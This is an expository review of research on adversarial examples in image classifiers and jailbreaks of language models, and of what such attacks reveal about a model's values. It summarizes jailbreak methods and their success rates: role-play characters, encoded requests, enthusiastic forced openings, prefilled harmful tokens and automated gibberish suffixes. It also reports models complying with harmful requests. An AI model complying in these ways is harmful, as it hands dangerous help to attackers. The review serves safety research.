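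Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, prove another theorem, titled "Jailbreak is unavoidable". They make two assumptions, neither of which concerns the model's values. The first is that safety training leaves harmful answers among those a model could give. The second is that an attacker can reword a request to shift the probabilities of the answers some distance toward the harmful ones. The guaranteed chance of a jailbreak then rises with that distance, and with the number of possible harmful answers relative to safe ones. The result depends heavily on the second assumption, since an attacker who can shift the probabilities far enough has almost succeeded already.

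### Are adversarial examples unavoidable?

Image classifiers also have impossibility theorems, and researchers have checked some of the assumptions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) treats an image with $n$ color values between 0 and 1 as a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one for each label. In high dimensions, if a region fills no more than half of the cube, nearly all of its volume lies close to its boundary, so a typical point in the region has a differently labeled point nearby.

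For a random image from a class with such a region, the classifier either mislabels the image or has an adversarial example within distance $\epsilon$ of it, with probability at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon}$$

$U$ is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, and it equals 1 if the images are spread evenly. With $U = 1$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the probability is above 99%. A distance of 1 is short, because the cube's diagonal is about 55 for a small color photograph with 3,072 values.

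The result holds for every classifier, however well it was trained, but it depends heavily on $U$. At $\epsilon = 1$ the guarantee disappears once $U$ passes about 145. Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, since neighboring pixels tend to have similar colors, so their $U$ could be far larger. The theorem also requires the classifier to label every point. A classifier that may answer "don't know" can therefore avoid the result, although an attacker could then push ordinary images into the "don't know" region. Shafahi and colleagues conclude that the question in their title is "ill-posed", because the limits depend on the data, the attacker's strength and how changes are measured.

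*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) works out when a robust classifier can exist. One necessary condition is that nearly all the images in at least one class lie within a volume that shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. If every class is concentrated in this way and the classes are far enough apart, a robust classifier does exist. Small changes to images rarely fool people, which suggests that natural images meet the necessary condition.

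Measurements also suggest that geometry isn't the whole explanation. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) estimated how vulnerable a classifier has to be, given how the images in a dataset are spread out and how many ordinary mistakes the classifier makes. For the CIFAR-10 photographs, with changes of up to 8/255, an error rate of about 29% under attack was compatible with the data, while the best hardened classifier of the time had a rate of 53%. For handwritten digits the gap was much smaller, 8% against 11%. These estimates don't guarantee that any training method can find a classifier with the lower error rate.

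*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares the same images at several resolutions. As resolution rose, the classes took up an exponentially smaller share of the space, which violates a key assumption of most impossibility theorems, yet attacks became easier. The researchers leave open whether the data or the networks' architecture is responsible.

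Ordinary training may be part of the problem. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when two-layer networks are trained on clustered data, a standard training method favors solutions that do well on new data but are vulnerable to small changes, even though robust networks that fit the data exist. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) contains a similar result for the training images. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proves that adversarial examples also exist for untrained networks with random parameters. A random network has no values, so the existence of an adversarial example is at most weak evidence that a model has bad ones.

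### What different attacks reveal

With language models, the kind of attack can change the likelihood ratio considerably. Su and colleagues tested a safety-trained model on 100 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts. The model complied with none when they asked plainly and with 4% when they used persuasion. When they added text generated by an automated search, which usually looks like gibberish, it complied with 47%.

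Compliance with a plain request is the strongest evidence against a model. If someone asks outright for a nerve-agent recipe, a model that cares about preventing harm has every reason to refuse, and no trick can explain its failure to do so. Compliance is much more likely if the model has bad values or none. The main innocent explanations are that the developer never trained it to refuse, or that the developer and the tester disagree about what is harmful. Results also depend heavily on the choice of requests. The model that refused all 100 plain AdvBench requests complied with 27.5% of those in another collection, HarmBench.

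An attack that succeeds by using a false story that would justify the request is much weaker evidence, because such stories can fool a well-meaning model too. The ratio is close to 1, and it could even fall below 1 if the model refused until it was given the moral excuse. It rises again for requests so dangerous that hardly any story would justify them.

These judgments depend partly on whether the model internally represents the request as harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a model's internal activity represents how harmful a request is separately from the decision to refuse it. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used this finding to see which of the two fails in a jailbreak. It compared two small models' average activity on 300 harmful prompts and 300 harmless ones to obtain one signal for harmfulness and another for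 refusal, then measured both during successful attacks.

Telling the models to play an unrestricted character left the harmfulness signal strong but lowered the refusal signal. Using another program to reword the request lowered the harmfulness signal instead. Disguising requests as computer code suppressed both signals, and the models' activity looked much as it did for harmless prompts. Andreoletti's premise that models know a request is harmful even while complying therefore seems right for the first attack and wrong, at least initially, for the other two. The harmfulness signal returned in all three cases once the models began to answer, though less strongly for code, but this was too late to change the course of the answer.

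The role-playing attack seems to reflect worst on the models' values, because the models complied despite a strong signal of harm. That signal shows that the information was present, but it doesn't show that the models gave it any weight. Chua and colleagues then trained the models to connect their harm and refusal signals, and the average attack success rate fell to less than a quarter of its former level without the models refusing more harmless requests. The training seems to have repaired a weak connection between recognizing harm and refusing.

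If an attack works by changing a request's format, its success should get a likelihood ratio somewhat above 1. A well-meaning model may not recognize a harmful request disguised as code, so complying with one is only slight evidence that the model is undesirable. Compliance is stronger evidence when the request is just put in the past tense, because that hides nothing. If the harm becomes apparent partway through the answer, a model that finishes answering is more likely to be indifferent to harm than one that stops.

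Attacks that use meaningless text reveal the least about a model's values. The text gives the model no reason to comply, good or bad, and similar strings defeated the models trained never to write "purple". With enough computing time, a search for such strings may succeed against almost any undefended model, so the ratio is very close to 1. The model's behavior after the attack succeeds could reveal more. If it supplies the recipe and stops, the attacker's request explains everything it did. If it also suggests targets that nobody asked about, the request doesn't explain that, and bad values become a much more serious possibility.

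## Do the causes of vulnerability have anything to do with a model's values?

A successful attack is evidence about a model's values only if the weakness it exploits is related to those values. Most of the causes of vulnerability that researchers have proposed concern what a network learned from its data or how it stores what it learned.

*A frame for thinking about adversarial attacks vs jailbreaks*, a forum post by the researcher Jacob Pfau, divides attacks by what they exploit. A "cognition attack" exploits how a model processes its input. The attacker finds a strange input that badly combines internal mechanisms that are useful in general. A "generalization attack" exploits a gap in training. Pfau's example is a user who asks how to build a bomb because someone has threatened to kill them otherwise. Training on ordinary questions usually doesn't determine what a model should do in that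 case. Generalization attacks therefore bear more on a model's values, since they show whether training settled the model's behavior in situations the developer didn't foresee.

### Patterns that people don't see

Adversarial images mostly look like cognition attacks. The best-known explanation, from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues' *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), is that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that predict the correct label but that people don't notice and an attacker can easily reverse.

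Their definitions use a simple case with two classes, labeled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

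$\Delta(x)$ is the set of permitted changes to the image $x$. Furriness is probably a robust feature for telling dogs from trucks, because tiny changes to the pixels won't make a truck look furry. A non-robust feature may predict the label just as well on ordinary images, but small changes to the image can destroy or reverse the feature's correlation with the label.

To find out whether classifiers use such features, the researchers built a training set whose labels look wrong. For example, they might take a photograph of a dog, choose the label "cat", and adjust the pixels slightly until an ordinary classifier labeled the photograph "cat". They then added it to the training set as a cat, although a person would still see a dog. They trained a new network on only these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

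One version of the experiment used wrong labels chosen at random. A harder version used a fixed rule, so that every picture of a dog might be labeled as a cat. A network that learned from the visible content of those pictures would then call real dogs cats and get almost every test photograph wrong.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
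| Altered images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, labels shifted by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten categories, so guessing would score about 10%. The networks must have learned something true about dogs and cats from changes that people can hardly see. The fixed-rule result is more convincing because traces of visible content would have lowered the score under that rule, while with random labels they might have helped a little.

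Ilyas and colleagues also used a hardened classifier to build a training set that kept mainly the robust features. A network given only ordinary training on this set was fairly accurate even under attack, so the vulnerability comes at least partly from the data.

On this account, training rewards a classifier only for correct labels, so a faint texture in an image is as useful to it as an animal's ears if both predict the label equally well. The classifier is like a shop assistant who checks banknotes under ultraviolet light. The glowing ink is a real sign that a note is genuine, but customers can't see it, and a forger who can print it will fool the assistant with notes that look obviously fake to everyone else. The classifier perceives images differently from people, but this has no bearing on its values, if it has any.

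Later work has qualified this account without overturning it. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which would make the classifier's perception less alien than it seems. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether these features are as useful as ordinary ones, arguing that a network can't learn good general representations of images from them alone.

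Some adversarial examples don't use predictive patterns. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged this in 2019, citing examples that Preetum Nakkiran had built. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in a particular set of parameters. Such a bug is an accident of one training run, so it is even weaker evidence about the model's character.

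### Too many features in too little space

Two papers from 2025 trace vulnerability to adversarial attacks to superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A layer of a network produces a list of numbers, and researchers often think of each feature as a direction in the space those numbers define. In a layer with two numbers, only two directions can be at right angles to each other. If the layer represents seven features, some of their directions must overlap, so activating one feature partly activates others.

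Let $v_i$ be the direction of feature $i$ and $a_i$ the strength with which an input activates it. When the network reads the strength of feature $j$ from the layer's activity, $h$, it gets

$$v_j^\top h \;=\; a_j + \sum_{i\neq j} a_i\,(v_j^\top v_i)$$

The sum is interference from all the other features, and it is usually small because an ordinary image activates few features at once. Suppose "cat" overlaps by 0.1 with each of fifty unrelated features. A picture of a truck might activate two of them, each at a strength of 0.2, which adds only 0.04 to the reading for "cat". An attacker who activates all fifty at that strength adds 1.0, as much as a real cat might.

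Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes networks vulnerable, using toy networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. They varied how rarely each feature appeared in the data, since rarer features lead to more superposition. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced superposition, so in these networks each property affects the other.

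Gorton and Lewis have weaker evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18. Nobody can yet set the amount of superposition in such a network, so they could only compare ordinary and hardened versions using an indirect measure. The hardened versions seemed to have less. Gorton and Lewis think superposition might be the main cause of adversarial examples, but they grant that they can't tell from their experiments how much it contributes in real networks. They also use superposition to reinterpret the experiment with mislabeled images. They think a network can learn from the invisible patterns because these are overlapping combinations of features that are useful in themselves.

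*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) went further in showing how the attacks work. In a synthetic task, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded against a network with enough dimensions to give every class its own direction. In networks with fewer dimensions than classes, the classes' directions overlapped, and the overlaps predicted almost exactly which changes a standard attack would make.

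The same account helps explain why an attack on one network often works on another. The researchers trained pairs of networks from different random starting points. When the training data didn't determine how features were arranged, the networks arranged them differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When correlations in the data made every network arrange them in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

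Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers on real photographs, with all the information passing through a narrow layer. An attack that made a classifier mistake a truck for a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as expected from the overlaps between those classes. When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual side effects was 0.89. With ten dimensions, it was only 0.16. Superposition is therefore enough to cause vulnerability, as they conclude, but it isn't necessary, and it may matter little in networks with spare capacity.

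Language models also use superposition. Stevinson and colleagues point out that Llama 3 8B chooses among more than 128,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) using a representation with 4,096 dimensions. Features overlap because the network stores information efficiently, and they would overlap whether the information concerned kindness, cruelty or the spelling of place names.

### When training objectives conflict

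Researchers usually attribute jailbreaks to how models are trained. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that are still in use. The first is competing objectives. Developers train a language model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and an attacker can write a prompt in which refusing conflicts with the other two.

The researchers tested this on 32 harmful requests, taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety tests. GPT-4 complied with one when asked plainly, and with seven when also told to begin its reply with an enthusiastic opening. The proposed explanation is that the model has learned to follow harmless-looking instructions, such as the one to begin this way, and that a refusal after such an opening would be very unlike the text from which the model learned to write.

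Competing objectives are more plausibly connected to a model's values than any other cause discussed here. We would think badly of a chemist who helped a poisoner because refusing seemed rude. If a model consistently puts obedience above preventing serious harm, it has a priority its makers would reject.

But a second test suggests that obedience was not the main problem in this case. When the researchers replaced the enthusiastic opening with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 complied with only two requests instead of seven. The requests were just as harmful and the model still had an instruction to follow, so a model that simply valued obedience above safety should have complied about as often. The difference seems to come from how an enthusiastic sentence usually continues, although the sample is small.

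### When refusals cover less than abilities

Wei and colleagues call the other cause mismatched generalization. A model learns its general abilities from enormous and varied text, but its safety training covers far fewer kinds of input. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form without having learned to refuse it.

Their clearest example is requests written in a common computer encoding. When both the request and the answer were in this encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of requests and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 with 38%. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with only 3%, but its apparent resistance had nothing to do with better values. It complied less mostly because it couldn't read the encoding, and it failed in the same way on a harmless request.

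Claude v1.3 resisted every role-playing attack in the study, and there are signs that Anthropic had trained it against them. But it also refused a harmless request presented in the same role-play, so the training probably taught it to recognize the role-play format as well as harmful requests. At least one of the other attacks worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

Pfau classifies attacks that use encoded text as cognition attacks, which conflicts with this explanation. The classification matters in practice because he expects generalization attacks to decline steadily with more training data, and rewording or filtering the input to help with many cognition attacks. Both descriptions seem partly right. The attack is possible because the model is unusually able to read encoded text, but its failure to refuse what it reads is a gap in training.

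Wei and colleagues could confirm their account only indirectly because they had no access to the companies' training data or the models' parameters. It remains the leading explanation, though *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which calls it a prominent hypothesis, says that researchers still don't understand well enough why safeguards fail. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports further support for the account. The study combined attack techniques that a model can resist individually, to produce prompts less like anything in its safety training. It found that the combinations could get past the model's safeguards.

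Making a model larger won't necessarily solve either problem. It gives the model more abilities, each of which safety training has to cover, and leaves the conflict between objectives in place.

### Safety training that stops after the first few words

Safety training can also be too shallow within a single reply, mainly affecting its first few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* with two small models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B. Without safety training, the models gave harmful replies to 68.6% and 85.4% of 330 harmful requests. When the researchers forced each reply to open with an apology and the start of a refusal, then let the model write the rest, the rates fell to 2.1% and 1.0%, about as low as those of the safety-trained versions.

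Nobody had trained these raw models to refuse anything, but they had learned from ordinary text that people who begin by declining a request rarely go on to fulfill it. A few opening words can make even a model with no safety training refuse, so a refusal is also weak evidence of good values.

Safety training can take a shortcut by teaching the model those opening words and little else. Let $x$ be a harmful request and $h$ a harmful answer, with first token $h_1$ and remaining tokens $h_{>1}$. The probability of the whole answer is

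$$P(h \mid x) \;=\; P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

Training can reduce the probability of a harmful answer to zero by making the model never begin one, even if the model would certainly finish the answer once something else supplied the first token. Qi and colleagues compared models' predictions with and without safety training, and found that most of the change was in the first few tokens. The usual training methods do little to change later tokens. People who write example refusals start refusing at once, and if a model always starts with a refusal, training never penalizes what it would have written after a harmful start.

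When the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained Llama-2 model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. They then trained it further on 256 examples of replies that start harmfully and turn into refusals, mixed with ordinary answers to harmless requests. After this training, the rate fell to 2.8%, and the success rate of an automated search for attack strings fell from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model remained almost as good at ordinary tasks.

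A few hundred such examples more likely taught the model to stop partway through an answer, which it had never practiced, than gave it a new concern for other people. The problem also seems to persist. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a staged training method on three models. Compared with a standard method, the staged method suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly over the whole reply, and 2.7 times as strongly between the 20th and 100th tokens.

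Chua and colleagues saw the internal signal of harm return once a model began to answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the signal also grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. It is strongest when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, and much weaker in the words of the reply. Qi and colleagues' extra training worked, which suggests that the signal may simply have little connection with the choice of the next word, at least in the model they tested.

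### Why one jailbreak works on several models

A jailbreak written for one model sometimes works on another, even one from a different company. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied this in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, using 20 openly available models and 10,329 attack prompts. They made the prompts by applying 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests.

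The researchers measured how similarly two models represent text by using 10,000 harmless prompts, so that the models' refusal mechanisms would not affect the comparison. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that were closest to it in each model's internal activity, then calculated how much the two lists overlapped. When two models were highly similar, a jailbreak that worked strongly on one was always likely to work on the other. Transfer between dissimilar models varied widely.

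The researchers then made some pairs more similar. They trained a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers to 52,000 harmless requests, while preserving the student's own refusals of harmful ones. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42. Jailbreaks that worked on the student then worked better on the teacher, although the student's training included none of the teacher's answers to harmful requests.

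In the version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* published in 2026, Angell and colleagues attribute the transfer of jailbreaks between models to similar representations rather than to fragile safety training. Their experiment supports this explanation of transfer. It explains less about why a jailbreak worked on the first model, and gaps in safety training may still be part of the reason.

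Shared representations may not be necessary for transfer either. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks that directly altered a language model's internal activity could jailbreak that model but not others. It argues that attacks through ordinary inputs transfer more readily because models share the same kind of input.

Different jailbreaks may also work in similar ways inside a single model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery extracted a pattern of activity from one class of jailbreaks and used it to weaken others with quite different content. If many jailbreaks exploit one mechanism, a model that fails against ten of them may have only one defect, so counting successful attacks can overstate the evidence against it.

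### What the causes point to

| Cause | Main evidence | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive patterns that people don't see | Networks learn from images that look mislabeled | Perception |
| Blind spots in one set of parameters | Some adversarial examples use no predictive pattern | None of these |
| Superposition | Attacks fail in a synthetic task when features don't overlap | None of these |
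| Competing objectives | An enthusiastic opening makes compliance more likely | Limits of training, possibly values |
| Mismatched generalization | Models answer encoded requests that they would refuse in plain text | Limits of training |
| Safety training concentrated in the first tokens | A refusal opening makes untrained models look safe | Limits of training |
| Shared representations | Similarity on harmless prompts predicts transfer | None of these |

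A cause that all networks share can't by itself show that one of them is worse. Every human eye has a blind spot where the optic nerve leaves the retina, so an optician can't judge whether someone's sight is better or worse than other people's from their failure to see a dot placed exactly there. If superposition makes both well-aligned and misaligned networks vulnerable, a successful attack that exploits it is about as likely against one kind as the other, which means its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

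A difference in how vulnerable two models are can be evidence of whatever caused the difference, just as an unusually large blind spot can be a sign of disease. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with different amounts of weight decay, a common setting that keeps a network's parameters small. At the highest amount, the network represented images in about 6 dimensions instead of 29, and interference predicted the attacks much better. A developer could therefore make a classifier more vulnerable by changing one technical setting, without changing the classifier's purpose.

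We learn more about the developer from differences in safety training. If one company trains its model to recover when a response starts out harmful and another doesn't, the second model will be easier to attack, and its developer may deserve criticism for that.

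## Are attack-resistant image classifiers more like people?

A classifier that resists adversarial attacks agrees with people in at least one respect, since changes too small to matter to a person don't alter the label it gives an image. If it resists attacks because it recognizes objects by the features that people use, it should also agree with people about other images. Vulnerability would then be good evidence that a model perceives things differently from people.

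### Altered images that also affect people and monkeys

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used neural networks to compute changes to photographs. People then saw each altered photograph for a fifth of a second and labeled it as one of nine kinds of animal. The researchers measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the color values ($p = 2$). Two unrelated photographs typically differ by about 130 on this scale, and most of the tests allowed changes of up to 30.

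When the researchers computed the changes with an ordinary ResNet-50, people still nearly always named the original animal. When they used a version hardened by adversarial training, about 90% of people's answers no longer named it. Changes aimed at a particular animal led people to choose that animal 60% of the time when computed with the hardened network, compared with 11% for guessing, but had no effect when computed with the ordinary one.

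The hardened network had learned to ignore many of the patterns that people don't notice, so the search had to find changes that also looked meaningful to people. But people needed changes about twice as large as a similar hardened network did. Networks hardened against changes of up to 10 were also less effective at altering people's answers than networks hardened against changes of up to 3.

In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar contrast in two macaques. They recorded activity in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system, and used an ordinary and a hardened ResNet-50 to predict how it would respond to photographs. The two networks predicted the responses about equally well. The researchers then used each network to alter photographs in steps meant to raise or lower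 the response by set amounts. In the first monkey, the correlation between intended and actual responses was 0.86 for the hardened network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second, it was 0.71 and 0.31.

Two networks that differ in this way can still predict equally well because features occur together in ordinary photographs. Faces usually come with hair or fur, so a network that relies on fur can predict the activity of a cell that responds to the outline of a face. If an experimenter adds fur without changing the outline, the prediction fails. The altered images fit this explanation, since those from the hardened network emphasized the contours of faces and those from the ordinary one emphasized textures such as hair and fur.

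The evidence from ordinary images is mixed. *Increasing neural network robustness improves match to macaque V1 eigenspectrum* reports that hardened networks are better at predicting responses in V1, an early visual area. But Qian, Geisler and Wei (2026), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, found no benefit in two later areas. For each pair of categories, such as cars and boats, they found the combination of activity that best separated the two and used it to score how strongly each image counted as a car rather than a boat. They then correlated a network's scores with a monkey's.

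The correlation between two monkeys was 0.57. The average correlation between networks and monkeys was 0.29 for 43 ordinary networks and 0.27 for nine hardened ones. The hardened networks had an average correlation of 0.69 with one another, so adversarial training seems to have made them more alike without making them more like monkeys.

### Resistance or training?

Comparing hardened networks with ordinary ones can't show whether resistance to attack matters in itself, because adversarial training might change a network in other ways. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, investigated this with "metamers", stimuli that differ physically but produce the same response. They made each one by adjusting random noise until a network's activity at a chosen stage nearly matched its activity for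 a real photograph. From that stage on, the network responds almost identically to the two images. If it discards only differences that people also ignore, people should be able to recognize the metamer.

Adversarial examples show that a network reacts to differences that people ignore. Unrecognizable metamers reveal the opposite error, in which the network ignores differences that people notice. Adversarial training directly penalizes only the first error.

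Even so, adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognize. Metamers from the late stages of ordinary networks mostly looked like noise, and people who had to assign them to one of 16 categories did little better than guessing. People did better with metamers from adversarially trained networks, though still worse than with real photographs. Training on random changes of the same size didn't have this benefit.

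Across 26 visual models, resistance to attack correlated at 0.73 with how easily people recognized the metamers. Most of this correlation came from the difference between hardened and ordinary networks. Among 25 hardened models, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant. Feather and colleagues also compared two modified versions of the network AlexNet that were about equally hard to attack, and people recognized one version's metamers much more easily than the other's. They concluded that something about adversarial training, rather than robustness itself, makes metamers more recognizable. The training is a confounder because it increases both resistance to attack and likeness to people.

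### A comparison of 118 models

The largest comparison is *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, by Blaine Hoak, Kunyang Li and Patrick McDaniel. They scored 118 image models on the 106 BrainScore benchmarks, which fall into three groups. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activity with recordings from the visual cortex of primates. Behavioral benchmarks compare its classifications with people's. Engineering benchmarks measure how well it handles distorted or unusual images. The researchers then attacked every model at three strengths with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and calculated how well a model's average score in each group predicted its accuracy under attack.

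| Benchmarks | Most variance in robustness explained | Attack strengths with a significant link |
|---|---|---|
| Neural | 13% | All three |
| Behavioral | 7.1% | Weakest only |
| Engineering | 27% | Two weakest |

Predicting each model's accuracy under attack from its neural score would reduce our squared error by at most 13% compared with guessing the average for every model. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36, which is too weak for us to infer much about any one model.

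The engineering benchmarks predicted attack resistance best, but they don't really measure human-likeness. A model that mislabels a photograph before an attack usually mislabels it afterward too, so a generally accurate model has an advantage both on these benchmarks and under weak attacks. This advantage could account for much of the 27%.

Some individual benchmarks correlated with robustness considerably better than the averages did. Several of the best involve texture or shape. Two measure how well a model predicts the responses of early visual areas to images of textures. Others use pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and measure how often a model classifies by shape. The paper's conclusion describes the strongest benchmarks as measuring a preference for texture over shape, but a high score on the conflict tests means the reverse.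 This suggests that resistant models rely more on shape, as people do. But many behavioral benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness under the two stronger attacks, so models that behaved more like people on those tests tended to be easier to attack.

How the researchers chose the 118 models also matters. BrainScore had results for 434, but 237 were private submissions or obsolete, and another 72 wouldn't load or didn't suit the test images. The researchers also dropped all seven models with a "VOne" front end, which simulates the primary visual cortex, because AutoAttack couldn't run on them properly. Earlier work had presented VOne models as both more brain-like and more robust. Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests overestimated their robustness. That may be right, but the sample still lacks a group of models directly relevant to the question. The remaining models also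 aren't all independent, since nine are versions of a single network, ReAlnet.

The attacks were weak. They changed each color value by at most 0.25, 0.5 or 1 step on the scale from 0 to 255, whereas the usual test of hardened classifiers allows four. An ordinary image file can't store a change of a quarter of a step. The choice was sensible, because stronger attacks would have brought many models' scores close to zero and made the models impossible to tell apart. But the results are mainly about small differences among fairly vulnerable models, and the ranking might change under stronger attacks.

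The most serious limitation is that the correlations don't control for architecture or adversarial training. The sample mixes many ordinary networks with a few hardened ones. As the metamer experiments showed, a difference between two such groups can produce a correlation across the whole sample that nearly disappears within each group. We therefore can't tell from these results whether two models with the same design and training would differ in human-likeness if one were harder to attack.

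### Pictures that divide hardened classifiers

Reznik and colleagues designed pictures, known as "controversial stimuli", to make pairs of attack-resistant classifiers disagree. Very different models can fit ordinary data about equally well, so experimenters can learn more from cases where the models' predictions conflict.

The researchers didn't alter photographs. They used a generator, a network that turns a list of numbers into a picture, and searched for numbers that would produce a controversial one. If the first classifier should see category $A$ and the second should see category $B$, the search tries to make this quantity small:

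$$-\log f_1(A \mid x) \;-\; \log f_2(B \mid x)$$

Here $f_1(A \mid x)$ is the probability that the first classifier gives to $A$ for picture $x$, and $f_2(B \mid x)$ is the probability that the second gives to $B$. The sum approaches zero only when both classifiers are nearly certain of their conflicting answers. The four classifiers formed six pairs. The researchers made three pictures for every pair of classifiers and every ordered pair of eight categories, such as "golden retriever" and "container ship", for a total of 1,008. Each of the 60 participants judged 168 pictures and said how sure they were of each choice.

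Each classifier matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures built to make it disagree with another model. The majority choice of the other people who saw the same picture matched a participant's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten viewers labeled the same way, or when people said they were certain.

Part of this result follows from the design. Each choice a person makes matches exactly one of the two classifiers' predictions, so the four scores have to average about 50%. Individual scores could still have been far from 50%. In a simulation where people's choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. If any of the four classifiers had the same boundaries between categories as people, it would have scored well above 50%.

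The test is therefore severe, but it doesn't measure how often classifiers agree with people on ordinary pictures. Suppose two classifiers each match people's choice between two labels on 95% of ordinary pictures, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 9.5% of pictures, and each will match people on half of those. If each matched people on only 70% of ordinary pictures, they would disagree on 42%, but each would still match people on half of those. A score of 50% on controversial pictures is compatible with either rate of agreement on ordinary ones.

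Seventeen other hardened classifiers, which the researchers hadn't used to make the pictures, give a better estimate of the general gap between hardened classifiers and people. On average, these classifiers agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The 14-point difference may still exaggerate the gap on ordinary pictures, because pictures that are hard for some hardened classifiers may be unusually hard for others trained in similar ways.

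Within this group, models that did better under attack didn't agree significantly more with people. With only 17 models, a moderate link could easily be missed, but the result is consistent with the weak correlation among hardened models in the metamer study. One likely reason is that adversarial training covers only a small range of changes, and the generated pictures fall outside it, so the training doesn't directly teach models where one category should end and another begin.

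All 21 classifiers were hardened, so the experiment doesn't show that adversarial training fails to help. Reznik and colleagues point to earlier experiments that compared ordinary classifiers with hardened ones on simpler, low-resolution images. People tended to agree with the hardened ones.

### Adversarial images and human viewers

People aren't completely immune to adversarial images. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, computed changes that fooled ten networks at once and showed the altered images to 38 people for about a sixteenth of a second. People made more mistakes on these images than on images with the same changes flipped upside down, which should have damaged the picture about as much. In another test, people had to choose between two wrong answers, such as "cat" or "dog" for an airplane, and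 they chose the attacker's target more often than chance. The changes were large, at 32 steps or more out of 255, and people with unlimited time generally weren't fooled.

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used changes as small as two steps. For example, they might show someone two versions of a photograph of an omelet, one altered toward "cat" and the other toward another category, and ask which looked more like a cat. With the smallest changes, people chose the version altered toward the category in the question 52% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A neural network that the researchers hadn't used to compute the changes chose it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people was statistically reliable, but far too small to make anyone mistake an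 omelet for a cat.

Other studies used stranger images, some of which look like television static. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can often tell which label a machine will give such an image. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and machines was weak and varied greatly from person to person and image to image. Agreement fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as which labels participants could choose from. Some participants had probably been making educated guesses from features such as color.

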